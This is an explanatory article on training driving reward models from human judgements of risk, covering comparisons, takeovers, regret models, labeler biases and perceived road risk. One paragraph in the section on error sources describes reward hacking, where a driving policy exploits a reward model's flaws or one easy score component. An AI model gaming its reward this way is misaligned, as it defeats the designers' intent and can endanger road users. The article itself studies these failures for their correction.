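# Learning reward models from human judgements of driving risk, and how they can penalise the wrong decisions

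## How human judgements of driving become a reward

Reward learning is a way to train a machine when nobody can specify exactly what it should aim for. People judge examples of its behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the machine until it scores well on that model. In automated driving, many of these judgements are about danger, such as whether the car passed too close, braked too late or left a pedestrian enough room. People's sense of risk therefore shapes what the car learns to avoid, and a mistake in their judgements or in the model's predictions can teach it to avoid the wrong thing.

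One reason to use human judgements is that hand-written goals can go badly wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reward and found that 13 of them rewarded rules of thumb, such as keeping near the lane centre, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such rules can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty on lane changes would also apply to a car that moves over to keep away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

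### A van, a pedestrian and some terms

A car is driving at 40 km/h along a narrow two-way street. A van is stopped at the kerb, and a pedestrian waits by its front bumper, half hidden. The oncoming lane is empty. The car can keep its speed and course, slow to 20 km/h and move out over the centre line, or stop behind the van.

The *policy* is the program that makes this choice from what the car observes. It assigns a probability to every action in every state. A *trajectory* is a path with its timing, either driven or proposed. *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical format of eight points at half-second intervals, covering four seconds, with the car's heading at each point. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the sum of the rewards over a trajectory is its *return*. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A *reward model* is a function,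 fitted to human judgements, that computes the rewards. If its output measures danger, that output is called a *risk score* and can enter the reward as a penalty.

*Objective risk* is the probability and severity of harm, which analysts estimate from crash records, physics or simulation. *Perceived risk* is how dangerous people say a situation is or feels. The two often agree, but they can differ. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of the car, which takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 km/h, the car stops within about 8 metres. At 40 km/h, it travels 11 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. The objective risk also depends on how often a pedestrian steps out at that spot, which a viewer cannot tell from a four-second clip.

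Slowing down and swinging out is the right decision here, so a low score from the reward model would be a *false penalty*. It would be a *missed penalty* if the model gave a good score to the smooth pass at 40 km/h, perhaps because the pedestrian happened to stay put in the recording.

### Ratings, comparisons, reasons and takeovers

A *labeler* is a person whose judgements serve as training or test data. The simplest judgement to ask a labeler for is a rating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a score from 1 to 10 and fits the reward model by squared error, so that the model's rewards, added up over the clip, come close to the score. The study used simulated feedback, not human ratings. If a labeler gives the fast pass a 3, the learner can infer roughly how bad the clip was as a whole, but not which moment was bad, why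 it was bad, or what driving the labeler considers normal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they had expected of it. If ratings work the same way, a 3 from someone who expected a cautious car and a 3 from someone used to hurried taxis describe different driving. Detailed scoring rules can reduce this difference, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, gives its raters such rules.

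In a comparison, the labeler watches two clips and picks the better one. Researchers use comparisons widely because they assume, as Metz and colleagues note, that people find them easier than absolute scores. The two clips can start from different states, whereas correcting a robot only ranks paths from one starting state. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons across all trajectories therefore leave fewer candidate rewards than corrections do, at least for rewards that are weighted sums of features. But a comparison gives no information about behaviour that both clips share, such as crossing the centre line. The labeler also has to pick one clip as better even when both show reckless driving.

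A stated reason fills part of that gap. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people compare clips from a car-racing game and explain their choices. The reason sets the strength of the label. For example, a preference might count as 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe and as 0.75 if the chosen one was merely faster. If several reasons apply, only the most severe counts, so the learner gets no information about the rest. *QuickLAP* (2025) instead uses a driver's explanation to work out which measured feature the driver cared about when intervening, such as speed or the distance to traffic cones or puddles.

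Verbal feedback is also ambiguous, because a robot can satisfy it in several ways. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water, which the robot satisfies by never moving. Similarly, a car told that it is "too close to the pedestrian" could obey by slowing, by swinging out, or by parking behind the van and staying there.

A *takeover*, also called an intervention or a disengagement, happens when a human driver takes control from the automated system. Takeovers are attractive because they require no extra effort from the labeler, but they are the hardest of these signals to interpret. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping and whatever the robot was about to do. By this account, a driver who brakes beside the van has ranked her braking above the car's plan. But the car never carried out its plan, so the learner has to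 reconstruct it and may get it wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that developers log the proposed action, the executed action and the trigger. It also separates takeovers that get the machine out of danger from those that show it how to finish the task, because the two teach different things.

Timing makes the signal even less precise, because people react late and then overcorrect. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe one remedy from earlier work. It treats driving without intervention as good enough, and treats the period from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the driver hands back control as bad. Their own speed controller, built at Porsche, extends each recorded pedal press backwards in time by half its length (three seconds at most) and then averages the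 driver's speed with the system's. Even so, they write, nobody can derive the driver's exact preference from the intervention.

When a model learns about risk from takeovers, the driver's motive for taking over is a bigger problem than the timing. In an earlier road study that Schwager and colleagues cite, most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary speed changes unrelated to traffic. A model trained to treat each of these takeovers as a sign of danger would rate many harmless curves as risky.

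The human's action is not always the better one either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, judged by each action's value under a reference for good behaviour. These figures come from simulated robot tasks, so they do not transfer to drivers, but they do show that a takeover is weak evidence about the exact action to copy.

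### From a choice to a number

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) be the reward model's total for clip A, summed over its steps, and R(B) the same for clip B. The probability that a labeler prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's total rises further above the other total. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies this same method to driving and has annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two trajectories.

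In the van example, clip A is the slow pass and clip B is the fast one. A half-trained reward model might give A 0.15 at each of its eight steps, so R(A) = 1.2. It might give B 0.1 at seven steps and −0.3 at the step beside the van, so R(B) = 0.4. The formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 in 100 labelers would pick A.

Now a real labeler picks A. Fitting by *maximum likelihood* means setting the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The training program does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss, which here is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. An adjustment that widens the gap to 1.5 raises the probability to 0.82 and cuts the loss to 0.20. Had the labeler picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the adjustment would have narrowed the gap. Training repeats this over the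 whole set of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences. An answer of "I can't decide" becomes a label of 0.5, which pulls the totals together. A label of 0.75, for a preference with an ordinary reason, pulls the gap towards 1.10, while a label of 1 keeps pushing it wider.

Nothing in the procedure says which of the eight steps earned the labeler's dislike. The model has to infer that from many other pairs.

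The resulting numbers have no zero that separates safe from unsafe, because adding 5 to every clip's total leaves all the predicted choices the same. The size of the gap between two clips depends on how many labelers agree, so a larger gap need not mean a larger difference in risk. If 80 of 100 pick the slow pass, the best-fitting gap is ln(80/20), about 1.4. If 95 of 100 prefer gentle braking to jerky braking on an empty road, the gap is about 2.9, even though nobody's life is at stake. The formula also assumes that a single number captures what people want and that labelers do not differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these assumptions as often violated in practice.

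### Training and testing the policy

A driving policy usually learns first by imitating recorded human driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the training that follows. In reinforcement learning, the policy proposes trajectories, the reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An extra term in the objective usually keeps the policy close to its imitation-trained starting point.

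Many recent driving systems use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy proposes several plans for the same scene. Each plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four plans for passing the van score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so the advantages are about 1.1, 0.6, −0.2 and −1.6. Training makes the plans with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Liu and colleagues use GRPO with a rule-based score for collisions, road compliance, comfort and progress. A reward model fitted to human judgements can replace that score.

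GRPO only ranks the plans the policy proposes. If none of the four plans crosses the centre line, training cannot reinforce that manoeuvre. Yang and colleagues also warn that the policy learns little from a group of plans with similar scores, and if the scores are identical, every advantage is zero. When the scores are nearly tied, dividing by their small standard deviation can enlarge a difference that is only noise in the reward model.

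Some methods don't use a separate reward model, but human judgements still determine what the policy learns to avoid. Direct Preference Optimization trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected behaviour. After a round of imitation learning, *TakeAD* (2025) applies this method to takeovers by expert drivers.

One way to check whether the training worked is an *open-loop* test, which scores a plan against a recording that does not react. The pedestrian by the van does what she did in the recording, however fast the car approaches. In a *closed-loop* test, the plan affects what happens next, because the car moves, sees the street from its new position and must decide again. In the better simulators, other road users also respond. Small steering errors can add up in a closed loop until the car leaves the road, and an open-loop score cannot reflect this. The labels have a similar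 limit, because a person judging a proposed path on a recorded scene has to imagine how everyone else would have reacted.

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, simulates a few seconds of motion, but in its first version the policy plans once and the scene never responds. Yang and colleagues therefore count it as open-loop, despite its name. They class Bench2Drive, which runs in a simulator with reactive traffic, as fully closed-loop.

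### Three places where the error can enter

Labelers may misjudge risk. When a car passes a pedestrian half hidden by a van, they may mark down a slow pass even though the car could have stopped in time, or approve a fast one because nobody got hurt in the clip. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also reproduce these mistakes.

A reward model can learn the wrong rule from sound judgements. Suppose that in most training clips where a car crossed the centre line, it crossed into oncoming traffic, and the labelers rightly disliked those clips. A model can fit their choices by penalising the crossing itself, and it will then also penalise a car that crosses the line to pass the van on an empty street. This is *causal confusion*, which means scoring by a feature that merely accompanied what people cared about. It is a kind of *misgeneralisation*, in which a model fits the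 training judgements well but scores unfamiliar situations wrongly.

Training may also push the policy towards plans that the reward model scores wrongly. Suppose the model has learned that more distance from pedestrians is better, which was true in every clip it saw. No clip showed a car standing 30 metres short of a parked van for no reason, so no labeler objected to one. If the policy samples that plan and the model scores it highly, training makes the plan more common, and a flaw that hardly mattered on recorded driving starts to affect how the car regularly drives. Gaining reward through behaviour that the designers did not want is called *reward hacking*. Knox and colleagues include it among their checks for badly designed rewards, and Yang and colleagues note that a policy can raise a composite driving score by exploiting one easy component.

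Different checks catch these errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, by its calibration (whether choices it gives a 70 per cent probability are made 70 per cent of the time) and by the behaviour of the policy trained on it. Held-back comparisons can reveal a wrong rule if they include streets unlike those in the training set. A misjudgement that all the labelers share will also appear in the held-back answers, so someone has to compare the labels with crash records or physics to find it. A policy's drift towards situations the reward model scores wrongly shows up only after training, when people examine how the car drives.

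## Why a reward fitted to cautious judgements can penalise the right decision

A reward model can predict its labelers' choices perfectly and still punish a car for joining a motorway in the right way. A small invented example shows how. Suppose the reward for a clip is

R = a·s + b·h

where s is 1 if the car slows down and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the hazard in the clip, from 0 to 1. Training has to find the weights a and b. If people care about hazard and nothing else, a should be zero and b should be negative.

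### A merge that the training clips leave out

All the training clips come from a town. In every pair, one car slows down (s = 1, h = 0.1) and the other keeps its speed (s = 0, h = 0.4), and labelers prefer the slowing car 80 per cent of the time. The slowing clip earns a + 0.1b and the other earns 0.4b, so the gap between them is a − 0.3b. The Bradley-Terry formula fits an 80:20 split best with a gap of 1.386, so training looks for weights with

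a − 0.3b = 1.386

That is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. One solution, the hazard reward, has a = 0 and b = −4.62, so it penalises hazard and gives slowing no weight. Another, the slowing reward, has a = 1.386 and b = 0, so it rewards slowing and gives hazard no weight. Both predict the 80 per cent exactly, and both reach a loss of 0.50 per comparison, the lowest possible for an 80:20 split. More town clips of the same kind, or a test on held-back ones, therefore cannot distinguish between them.

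The two rewards give opposite rankings at a motorway merge. A car that slows on the slip road has fast traffic closing on it from behind, so h = 0.5. A car that matches the speed of the traffic has h = 0.1. The gap in favour of slowing is now a + 0.4b. Under the hazard reward this is −1.85, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers slowing is 0.14. Under the slowing reward it is 1.386, and the probability is 0.80. Training on the slowing reward would teach a policy to brake on the slip road, because that reward wrongly penalises cars that merge correctly.

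Training programs often settle such ties by favouring small weights. The solution with the smallest a² + b² is (1.27, −0.38), which gives slowing a probability of 0.75 at the merge. Slowing gets most of the weight because s differs by 1 between the town clips while h differs by only 0.3. But if an engineer had recorded hazard on a scale from 0 to 10, the same tie-break would give (0.14, −0.42), and the probability of slowing at the merge would drop to 0.18. The labelers' choices are identical in both cases, so whether this car brakes depends on the engineer's choice of scale.

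The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons at merges. If 80 per cent of labelers prefer matching speed there, this adds a second equation to the fit, a + 0.4b = −1.386, and the two equations have a single solution, (a, b) = (0.20, −3.96). This solution puts nearly all the weight on hazard and removes the false penalty.

This works only if the labelers judge the merge correctly. Suppose they prefer slowing there too, again by 80 to 20, because slowing looks careful. The second equation becomes a + 0.4b = 1.386, and the solution is (1.386, 0), which is the slowing reward. Collecting more of these labels doesn't correct the error. It reduces the standard error on the 80 per cent from four percentage points with 100 labels to 0.4 with 10,000, which only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. A stronger preference makes the error worse. If 90 per cent prefer slowing at the merge,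 b is +1.16 and the model rewards hazard, because two weights can fit a preference for slowing that is strongest where slowing is most dangerous only if the weight on hazard is positive.

### Hazards that labelers miss

Sensible people could prefer slowing at the merge simply because they didn't notice the lorry behind. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this kind of mistake. For each pair of clips, the log-odds of a choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), are

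log-odds = η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that a labeler would find after careful study, β ≥ 0 is how strongly Δ affects the choice, and η is a default tendency that does not depend on Δ. Bradley-Terry fitting assumes that η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

Suppose Δ is −1.386 at the merge, which favours matching speed. Labelers who take in the whole scene (β = 1, η = 0) choose slowing 20 per cent of the time. Labelers who never see the lorry (β = 0) but tend to slow out of habit (η = 1.386) choose it 80 per cent of the time. A reward fitted to the second group's choices ranks slowing above matching speed, even though those choices reflect only habit. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults, because for any candidate reward there are defaults that reproduce the same choices. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same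 kind would help.

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive*, report that people prefer defaults when judging how automated cars should behave if a collision is possible but uncertain. Their two studies, with 1,638 participants, asked for moral judgements about critical situations, so the result makes a leaning towards slowing at merges plausible but doesn't measure it.

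Limited attention also makes an even split hard to interpret. If labelers split 50:50, the two clips may be equally good, or one may be far more dangerous in a way that few people spotted. Inattentive labelers also need to provide more labels. When βΔ is small, the minimum number needed to tell which of two clips is better grows with 1/(βΔ)², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

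A fitted reward can rank options wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three options with true values of 2, 1 and 0. In a driving version, A slows down and swings out around a half-hidden pedestrian, B only slows down, and C does neither. Suppose the pedestrian is easy to see in the recordings that pair B with C, but appears only for an instant in the pairs with A. Then 88 per cent of labelers might prefer B to C, while 60 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer A to C. No set of three scores can reproduce these percentages, because A's lead over C would have to equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and the percentages give A the same lead over both. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This reward ranks B above A, so training would discourage the swing that most labelers preferred.

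It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In 15,001 votes on pairs of chatbots, Xing found more inconsistency than chance would produce if each chatbot had a single score (p = 0.008). But assuming single scores made the fit only very slightly worse, and pooling voters with different tastes could also have caused the inconsistency.

The most practical advice is to treat near-even splits on dangerous pairs as a warning, and to record how long people take to answer. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not. For driving labels, this would help with comparisons that people know are hard. But a labeler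 who never sees the lorry may answer quickly and confidently, and showing the view behind the car is probably a better remedy in that case.

### The second after the clip ends

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that labelers compare the total reward inside each clip, but even an attentive labeler may not be doing this. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this total the *partial return*, because a clip covers only part of a journey, and argue that people often judge something else.

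Their alternative keeps the formula but replaces partial return with *regret*, which measures how far the driving in a clip falls short of the best possible driving. Less regret is better, so the order of subtraction reverses:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

To compute regret, let V\*(state) be the highest return that a policy can expect from a state, and let Q\*(state, action) be the expected return if the car takes that action and drives optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum of V\*(state) − Q\*(state, action) over its steps. A perfect decision adds nothing. If chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

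regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

In a hypothetical example, each second of progress earns 1 point, a scrape deducts 5, and a crash deducts 100 and ends the journey. Cars A and B each have ten seconds left to drive. Car A heads straight at a wall, and its four-second clip stops one second before the impact, when the car can no longer avoid the crash. Car B starts in a skid where the best available move is to scrape the wall and carry on, and it does so.

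Car A's partial return is 4, and car B's is 4 − 5 = −1. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people prefer car A with probability 0.99. Regret also includes the missing second. Car A could have earned 10 points from its starting position, but it earned 4 and faces a loss of 100, so its regret is 10 − (4 − 100) = 106. Car B could have earned at most 5, and it earned −1 with 6 still to come, so its regret is 5 − (−1 + 6) = 0. Knox and colleagues use a similar pair of clips and suspect that their readers would also choose the scrape.

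The mismatch matters because training fits the reward model to the labels even if the model misrepresents what the labelers were judging. If labelers prefer car B, a model based on partial return has to penalise something inside car A's clip, such as driving fast towards a wall. That penalty would then also apply to a car taking a bend with a wall on the outside, even if the car was never going to hit the wall. The labelers' judgement was sound, and the false penalty comes from the wrong assumption about what they were judging.

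Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on the preferences of people who had learned a delivery game. The game is played on a grid, where a van pays for fuel, can collect coins and must avoid sheep, with the rewards expressed in dollars. After exclusions, the data held 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50 per cent. This means the two models gave the choices people made a typical probability of 54 and 57 per cent respectively, so regret describes these people better, but neither model describes them closely. Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few labels. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving.

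### What enough comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that the reward is *identifiable* under the regret model, meaning that with unlimited labels, any reward that fits them best has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes that labelers actually choose by regret, that every possible pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often, and that the learner uses the regret model, can consider any reward function and finds the best fit.

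Training only on town driving breaks the assumption that the data cover every possible pair, so the merge example remains unsolved even if people judge by regret. A labeller who wrongly thinks slowing is the best move at a merge breaks the assumption that people choose by regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people recognise optimal behaviour less reliably where they have less expertise.

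Partial return has no such guarantee. It can fail when journeys differ in length. Suppose the true reward is −1 per second until the car arrives, so the best policy gets there quickly. Adding 2 to every second raises the total of each four-second clip by 8. This leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons of equally long clips cannot rule out the new reward. But the car now earns 1 point for every second on the road, and the best policy is never to arrive. Researchers often avoid this problem by making every training run the same length. Partial return can also fail when clips last a single step, because the labels then contain no information about how much a later reward should count relative to an immediate one.

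### One recording of a risky decision

Regret also separates the quality of a decision from its outcome. Risk depends on everything that could have happened, but each clip shows only one outcome. Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre saves ten seconds but ends in a collision once in 1,000 attempts. In the other 999 recordings it looks quick and clean, and a labeler who sees one of them has little reason to mark it down. A clip can also make a good decision look bad, as when a car rightly brakes hard for a child who is about to run into the road and the driver behind hits it.

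Knox and colleagues prove this with an example. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either w or −10 with equal probability, so the risk is worth taking only if w is above 10. Labelers who always choose the clip with the higher total reward will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether w is 9 or 11. Their labels therefore can't determine whether the risk is worth taking.

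The amount of disagreement among real labelers gives some information about how much better one clip is than another. But almost all of them prefer a clip without a crash, so their labels show that a collision is worse than waiting ten seconds and give very little information about how much worse. Whether a car should overtake depends on the size of that difference.

If people judged by regret, this problem would go away. With w at 11, they would prefer the risky action to the safe one even in a clip where the risky action lost. But they would have to ignore an outcome they had just watched, and psychologists have good evidence that people find this hard. *Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it, and *outcome bias* makes people judge a decision by how it turned out.

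*The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2019) describes hindsight research that presented a traffic situation either as text with diagrams or as a computer animation. Some people saw normal traffic, and others saw a driver's error without the accident that followed. In earlier research on legal cases, Roese and his students found that animation at least doubled hindsight bias compared with text and static diagrams, according to the University of Illinois' page *Neal J Roese*. This is a problem for reward learning because labelers usually watch moving scenes.

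Cutting the clip before the outcome may replace hindsight bias with another bias. In 2006, Roese and four colleagues reported in *The Propensity Effect* that hindsight bias reversed when people watched an animated accident and made their prediction shortly before the outcome. They were more confident of what was coming than people who already knew. The reversal did not occur with text descriptions, or when people made their prediction earlier. In a passage quoted in The Psychologist, a British magazine, the researchers wrote that animation can create "a biased feeling of knowing". A labeler who sees a car heading for a wall in a clip that stops early may therefore feel sure of a crash that the car would have avoided, and the clip could receive a false penalty.

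The evidence for outcome bias here comes from medicine. *Investigators are human too* (2025), a study of how people judge patient-safety incidents, found that people assigned more responsibility to the staff involved when outcomes were worse. Ratings of how avoidable the incidents were did not rise with severity, and averaged about 4 out of 5 throughout. The same pattern in driving labels would penalise sound decisions that ended badly, and would do most harm in datasets that deliberately collect crashes.

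None of these experiments measured comparisons made to train a reward, so the size of the effect in those comparisons is unknown. A developer could measure it with Calvillo and Gomes's design from *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*. One group stops each animation when they feel certain that an accident will occur. Another group watches the whole animation first and then sees it again. The difference in timing between the groups, in seconds, would measure how much knowing the ending changes people's sense of when the crash became inevitable.

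### Asking labelers to judge differently

If people judge outcomes when the algorithm expects them to judge decisions, one response is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on human judgements.) They randomly assigned people to a control group or a group they steered towards partial return or regret, then measured how well the intended model predicted each group's choices.

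| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's partial return or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
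| Reworded the question in a game with chance events | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

Showing people the regret or partial return on screen clearly affected their choices, but this requires the true reward, which nobody has in real training. Teaching people to calculate these values worked within the same game. Regret training did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. In the new game, the control group's choices already fitted regret closely, and better than the partial-return group's choices fitted partial return.

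Rewording the question is the easiest option and the closest to what a driving company could do. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about outcomes changed people's answers slightly, but asking about decision-making, the wording a developer worried about outcome bias would want, had no significant effect.

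In the game most relevant to risk, the researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could end badly. Asking people about decision-making again failed to move them significantly towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did (p < 0.05), although the researchers had designed that wording to make people consider where the van ended up. With ten people per group, this result may not be replicated, but it suggests that designers cannot easily predict how a question will affect people's judgements.

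Better agreement with a model did not always produce a better reward either. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the reward learned from their choices did worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the identifiability problems of partial return. Exclusions also weaken the comparisons between groups, because the people who remained may differ in more than the instructions they received. In the teaching experiment, the researchers removed 19 of 49 people for poor understanding or inattention. These were 1 of the 11 people in the regret group and 9 of the 19 in each of the other two. In the rewording experiment, they removed 33 of 60.

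A more basic objection is that steering labelers changes the judgement the developer set out to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. This is easy to defend in their game, because they taught everyone the same reward in advance and could check the results against it. On the road, nobody knows the reward, and developers ask people for judgements to find out what they consider dangerous. If a company trains its labelers to count slowing as good decision-making, their labels will agree with one another and with the company, and the learned reward will reproduce the company's rule at the motorway merge.

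Asking about decisions and outcomes separately is easier to justify, because the answers contain different information. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. A driving dataset could likewise record both whether a manoeuvre ended well and whether it was wise. But a labeller who believes slowing is always the careful choice will still pick the braking car when asked which one shows better decision-making.

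## What people rate as risky on the road

A reward model learns whatever ideas of danger its labelers share. Traffic psychologists have measured many of these ideas by asking people to rate road scenes. For *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues, 2023), 1,378 people each rated a random 100 of 210 dashcam images from roads around Karlsruhe, Germany. They answered "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation" on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). Each image's score was the average of about 650 ratings, multiplied by ten to put it on a scale of 0 to 100.

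They then ran an object-detection program, YOLOv4, which draws a box around each road user it finds. The number of people in view and the average size of the boxes, which are larger when road users are closer, predicted the scores fairly well. The predictions correlated with the scores at r = 0.62, which means the two measures account for about 38 per cent of the variation in the scores.

### Slow driving as a sign of danger

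Adding the camera car's speed raised the correlation to 0.75, even though the raters never saw the speed. Surprisingly, the predicted rating fell by 0.7 points for each extra metre per second.

The likely reason is that the driver had already slowed down for bends and crowded streets, so a low speed marked a scene that looked dangerous. Driving faster makes any given scene more dangerous, but people drive faster where the road looks safe. Still images may have strengthened the effect, because raters could not see when the car was barely moving. But de Winter and colleagues also cite video studies that found the same pattern, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.63.

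This is harmless for predicting ratings, but it would do damage as a penalty in a reward. When the car in the van example slows from 40 to 20 km/h, the formula raises its risk score by 3.9 points, which is a false penalty. The error is causal confusion rather than a labeling mistake, because slow driving only accompanied the danger that people saw. The researchers suggest that an automated car could slow down when perceived risk is high. If it used this formula, slowing would raise the score, which would make the car slow down further.

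The count of people in view could mislead in a similar way. Each person adds 2.3 points wherever they stand, so ten people on a pavement would add 23. The Karlsruhe images include streets that cars and pedestrians share, and de Winter and colleagues warn that the count may predict less well in cities with busy pavements.

Raters can also misjudge risk because an image shows them too little of the scene. The formula's largest underestimate was for an image of a railway crossing, which people scored at 49.7 and the formula at 30.4. The driver had presumably checked that it was safe to cross, but the narrow image may not have shown this.

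### Why agreement does not make raters right

To test whether the scores were repeatable, de Winter and colleagues split the participants into two halves and compared their average scores. The correlation was 0.98, so a new group of similar people would probably give almost the same scores. This does not show that the scores are correct, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares. If everyone overrated narrow lanes by 10 points, both halves would be 10 points too high and would still agree.

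Individuals agreed much less. On average, one person's ratings correlated with the group's scores at only 0.41. A reward model trained on one rating per clip therefore learns from very noisy labels.

People from different countries gave different average ratings but ranked the images similarly. The average rating was 24 among Ukrainians, 27 among Russians and 38 among Americans. Yet the image scores from Americans correlated at 0.82 with those from Ukrainians and Russians combined, close to the 0.86 that random groups of the same sizes would produce. The differences in average matter more for a reward fitted to ratings than for one fitted to comparisons, which record only the order, because a Ukrainian might give 24 to a street that an American gives 38. People who drove less than once a month ranked the images almost exactly as more frequent drivers did (r = 0.96).

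Some researchers set aside ratings on which people disagree. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, had 20 drivers continuously rate the risk in 113 recorded clips. They counted a rating as a true label only when enough drivers chose it, and they tested their model only on those moments. The model's accuracy of 87.9 per cent therefore excludes the disputed moments, which may include hazards that only a few drivers noticed.

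Their model also gives objects ahead of the car more weight than objects beside or behind it, because drivers mostly look ahead. This weighting is reasonable for predicting what drivers feel, but a reward that used it would underestimate the risk from a lorry closing in from behind at a motorway merge.

### Hazards that people overrate and underrate

To check whether raters are right, researchers need an independent measure of danger. Researchers at the University of Waikato had one for New Zealand's rural highways, where the national KiwiRAP programme scores every 100 metres of road. The score combines traffic volume with 13 features, such as lane width, bends and roadside hazards, that influence run-off-road, head-on and intersection crashes.

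Perceived risk broadly followed these scores, but *What's the risk?* (Charlton, Starkey and colleagues, 2014) found systematic errors. People overrated bends and narrow lanes and underrated intersections, narrow shoulders, power poles and ditches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why We Worry About Shark Attacks, Not Car Crashes*, drivers judged oncoming traffic and poor visibility accurately but ignored poles and ditches almost completely. A second New Zealand comparison, by the engineering consultancy Beca (2014), also found that drivers do not always perceive roadside hazards as risks.

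Bends, lane width, shoulder width, gradient and median barriers together predicted nearly 80 per cent of the variation in perceived risk across 77 locations. Poles, ditches and intersections were not among the predictors. Eye tracking showed that drivers did not look directly at the hazards they underrated, which may explain the error. More labels of the same kind would not correct it, as with the inattentive labelers in Xing's model.

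A reward that reproduced these judgements would penalise cars that take a bend at a suitable speed and fail to penalise cars that drive too fast close to a ditch. Failing to penalise the speeding cars may be worse than it looks. Charlton and colleagues suggest that roads with low perceived risk can become more dangerous because drivers take less care there, and a policy trained on the same perceptions could also learn to take less care.

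Road scores, however, rate the place rather than the decision, so a bend gets the same score whether a car takes it at 40 or 90 km/h. They can show that labelers overlook ditches, but not whether a particular manoeuvre beside a ditch was right.

### Drivers, passengers and viewers

Most people who label driving data watch it on a screen, and this changes what they find risky. Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, collected risk ratings at 13 points on a 180 km route. Thirteen people drove the route, ten rode as passengers and fourteen watched videos. The viewers gave the highest ratings and the drivers the lowest.

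The gap between drivers and viewers came from four straight stretches with good visibility. The groups did not differ significantly on bends and hills. Drivers and passengers rated the straight stretches as less risky than the bends and hills, while viewers rated both about the same. A reward fitted to viewers' ratings could therefore penalise normal driving on easy roads.

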